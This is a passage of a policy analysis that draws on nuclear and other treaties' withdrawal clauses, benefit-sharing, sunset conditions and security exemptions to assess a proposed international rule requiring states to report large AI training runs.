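The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has no security exception, but it lets members leave. Under Article X, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country" (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, UN Office for Disarmament Affairs). It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons. *NPT Withdrawal*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, explains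 that the notice should give the Council time to deal with any threat to peace.

North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), while inspectors were accusing it of breaking its obligations. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving. It claimed that its withdrawal would take effect the next day because it had already served all but one day of the notice period, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*.

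The Security Council did little on either occasion. In 1993, most members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and build no nuclear weapons. China objected, and the Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*. In 2003, China and Russia blocked even a joint statement, according to the Acronym Institute. North Korea has since carried out six nuclear tests. In May 2026, its UN envoy repeated that the treaty does not bind it, according to CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). The United States still disputes that North Korea ever validly left.

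Park argues in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the treaty nonetheless did an important job. Inspectors found credible evidence of cheating before North Korea left, and that evidence supported UN action and diplomacy. This is a fair defence of inspection, but it is less reassuring about Article X, because the Security Council did not act on a warning that came in time.

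Other agreements have handled departure differently. The examples come from a survey by Finke.

| Agreement | How a state can leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years' notice after a minimum term, no reason required | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Notice citing extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | One year's notice, after three years in force | United States, twice |
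| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Twelve months' notice, but a state at war stays bound until the war ends | Nobody |

If the reporting rule had only a withdrawal clause, the country would have to report all ten runs while it was a member and none after it left. Large powers would find this easier to accept than a permanent commitment. But a state could read its rivals' reports for years and then leave just before its most important run. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 12 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so a state that left on one day's notice, as North Korea claimed to do, could have a large unreported model within two weeks.

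Better drafting would remove part of this danger. A suspended withdrawal notice could expire, so that a state would have to start the process again. Members could also remain obliged to report any training run they began before leaving. A clause like the wartime one in the nuclear ban treaty would be stronger still, but no nuclear-armed state has accepted that treaty.

Omitting a withdrawal clause would not keep every member in the treaty, because international treaty law allows states to leave some treaties that lack one and, in rare cases, to cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving. Finke thinks an agreement limiting AI might face such a change if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

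### Unequal duties and benefits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members must give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors.

Article IV is part of what the other members received in exchange. It recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and entitles them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. States able to help must do so, with particular regard for developing regions. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so dissatisfied members had some leverage from being able to threaten not to renew it. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

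The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is vague about how much help with peaceful nuclear technology a state is owed and when it may lose its claim to that help. Joyner (2012) describes a growing view among Iranian officials that the West had denied Iran the benefits it joined the treaty to get. Western governments accused Iran of breaking its inspection obligations and imposed sanctions. The dispute was hard to settle because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. A state could also build up its nuclear industry with help under Article IV and later leave the treaty under Article X.

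Under the nuclear treaty, the states that gave something up received help in return. The United States and China would submit most of the reports under an AI reporting rule, but they would also be the countries best able to supply computing power and training, so they would need something else in return, such as a promise from other members not to host unreported runs.

Developing countries would have good reason to join. Few would have any runs to report, and they could gain the access to AI and the trained regulators they have asked for at the UN. The draft ban on superintelligence, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly offers AI infrastructure to states that join.

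The rule's gaps would depend on how closely negotiators followed the nuclear model. If the leading states exempted themselves as the nuclear powers did, the reports would leave out the world's most capable systems. If every state had to report, there would be no such gap, and the main abuses would involve the benefits. Rich members could promise a great deal and deliver little, or a recipient could use donated computing power for a secret run. Specific promises, such as China's offer of 5,000 training places, would reduce the first problem because they can be measured, unlike a promise of "the fullest possible exchange".

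### Limits that lapse or loosen

A government may accept a five-year restriction when it would refuse a permanent one. Finke examines how an agreement limiting the size of training runs might end or relax, assuming that China and the members of NATO have signed it. The treaties he surveys offer little guidance, because none sets out conditions for deciding that its purpose has been met, and most deal only with states that want to leave early.

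Finke rates possible conditions for raising the limit by how well they reflect the real danger, how easily members can verify them, how much freedom they leave states, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. The table shows some of his ratings.

| Condition for raising the limit | Tracks the danger | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date passes | Low | High | Medium | High |
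| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and other preparations have advanced | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The condition that best tracks the danger is also hard to define. In Finke's example, a company paid testers to make its AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did within five days when the company opened a challenge to the public. A treaty that had relied on the earlier result would have raised its limit too soon. Requiring that no incidents occur has a different flaw, because anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident.

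Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. His plan would set limits before the research, unlike the 1985 ozone convention, because AI moves much faster than damage to the ozone layer did.

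His plan favours governments that want the limit to end, because if an extension requires everyone's agreement, any one of them can reject every proposed condition and wait for the limit to expire. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide instead. That would make obstruction harder, but a great power that lost the vote might leave the treaty.

A reporting rule that expires after five years might appeal to governments that cannot predict what AI will be like in 2031. The country in the example would have to report all ten runs while the rule was in force. But its developers could delay their most sensitive runs until the month after it expired, and companies would know when to lobby against renewal. A country might also stop participating early. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was extended once, for five years, but Russia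 suspended its participation before that term ended, and the treaty has now expired.

Members may also need to tighten a reporting rule over time. MIRI's researchers assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a given model to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in five years, so the reporting threshold would have to fall to keep covering it.

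### What current AI texts use

Existing AI texts rely mainly on exclusion.

| Text | What it leaves out | How a state can leave | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Only by leaving the EU | EU courts |
| Council of Europe convention | National defence, national security and most research before release | About three months' notice, no reason required | The states concerned, by negotiation |
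| UN resolution on the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | The military domain | Not applicable, since it imposes no rules on states | Nobody |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, 2026 | Information that a state considers inconsistent with its national security to share | Not applicable, since it is voluntary | Nobody |

The A Coruña wording works like a very broad security exception. WAICO's founders have described no binding safety duty that a member would need an exemption from. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, also loosened rules by postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but it did so through ordinary legislation, not under conditions agreed in advance.

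None of these texts combines a binding limit on frontier AI with benefits for those who accept it, or creates an independent body to review security claims between rival powers.

### The price of membership

Many diplomats believe exceptions are needed to get states to join. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the Council of Europe's exemptions as "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". The United States makes a stronger version of the argument at the WTO, calling litigation over essential security "futile" because no state will give up a measure it considers vital. Its own refusal to lift the steel tariffs supports the point. A rule that a great power will break anyway may harm the treaty more than an exception would.

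Critics answer that the exemptions cover the uses that most need rules. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies to companies as well as public bodies. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, found from the negotiating documents that governments had weakened the convention's protections as they drafted it. ECNL (2023), a European legal organisation that works with civil society groups, had urged governments to follow human rights treaties. Under the UN covenant on civil and political rights, for example, a state may restrict certain rights for national security, but only by law and as far as necessary.

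More than 170 states have accepted the covenant, which is good evidence against the claim that states will join only if security is wholly exempt. Many of them also violate it, which suggests that joining did little to constrain them. A frontier AI rule with inspectors would be harder to sign and then ignore.

Exemptions also don't reliably bring in the states that matter most. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña declaration, even with its broad exemption. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe convention, but a signature alone does not bind the United States to carry it out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, has about 190 members even though it imposes strict duties on most of them. Many joined because it offered them some protection from nuclear-armed neighbours as well as access to technology.

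Whether an exemption is reasonable also depends on the danger. A state has a good case for hiding what a military model can do, because a rival could use that knowledge against it. It has a much weaker case for exempting the model from every safety rule, since a system that escaped from an army's data centre would be no less dangerous than one that escaped from a company's. The reporting rule could let a government withhold details of a run but not its existence, much as chemical inspectors accept covered equipment in a plant they are allowed to enter. The country in the example would then report ten runs. For the military run, it would give the size and confirm that it had tested the model for loss of control, but leave the site and purpose blank.
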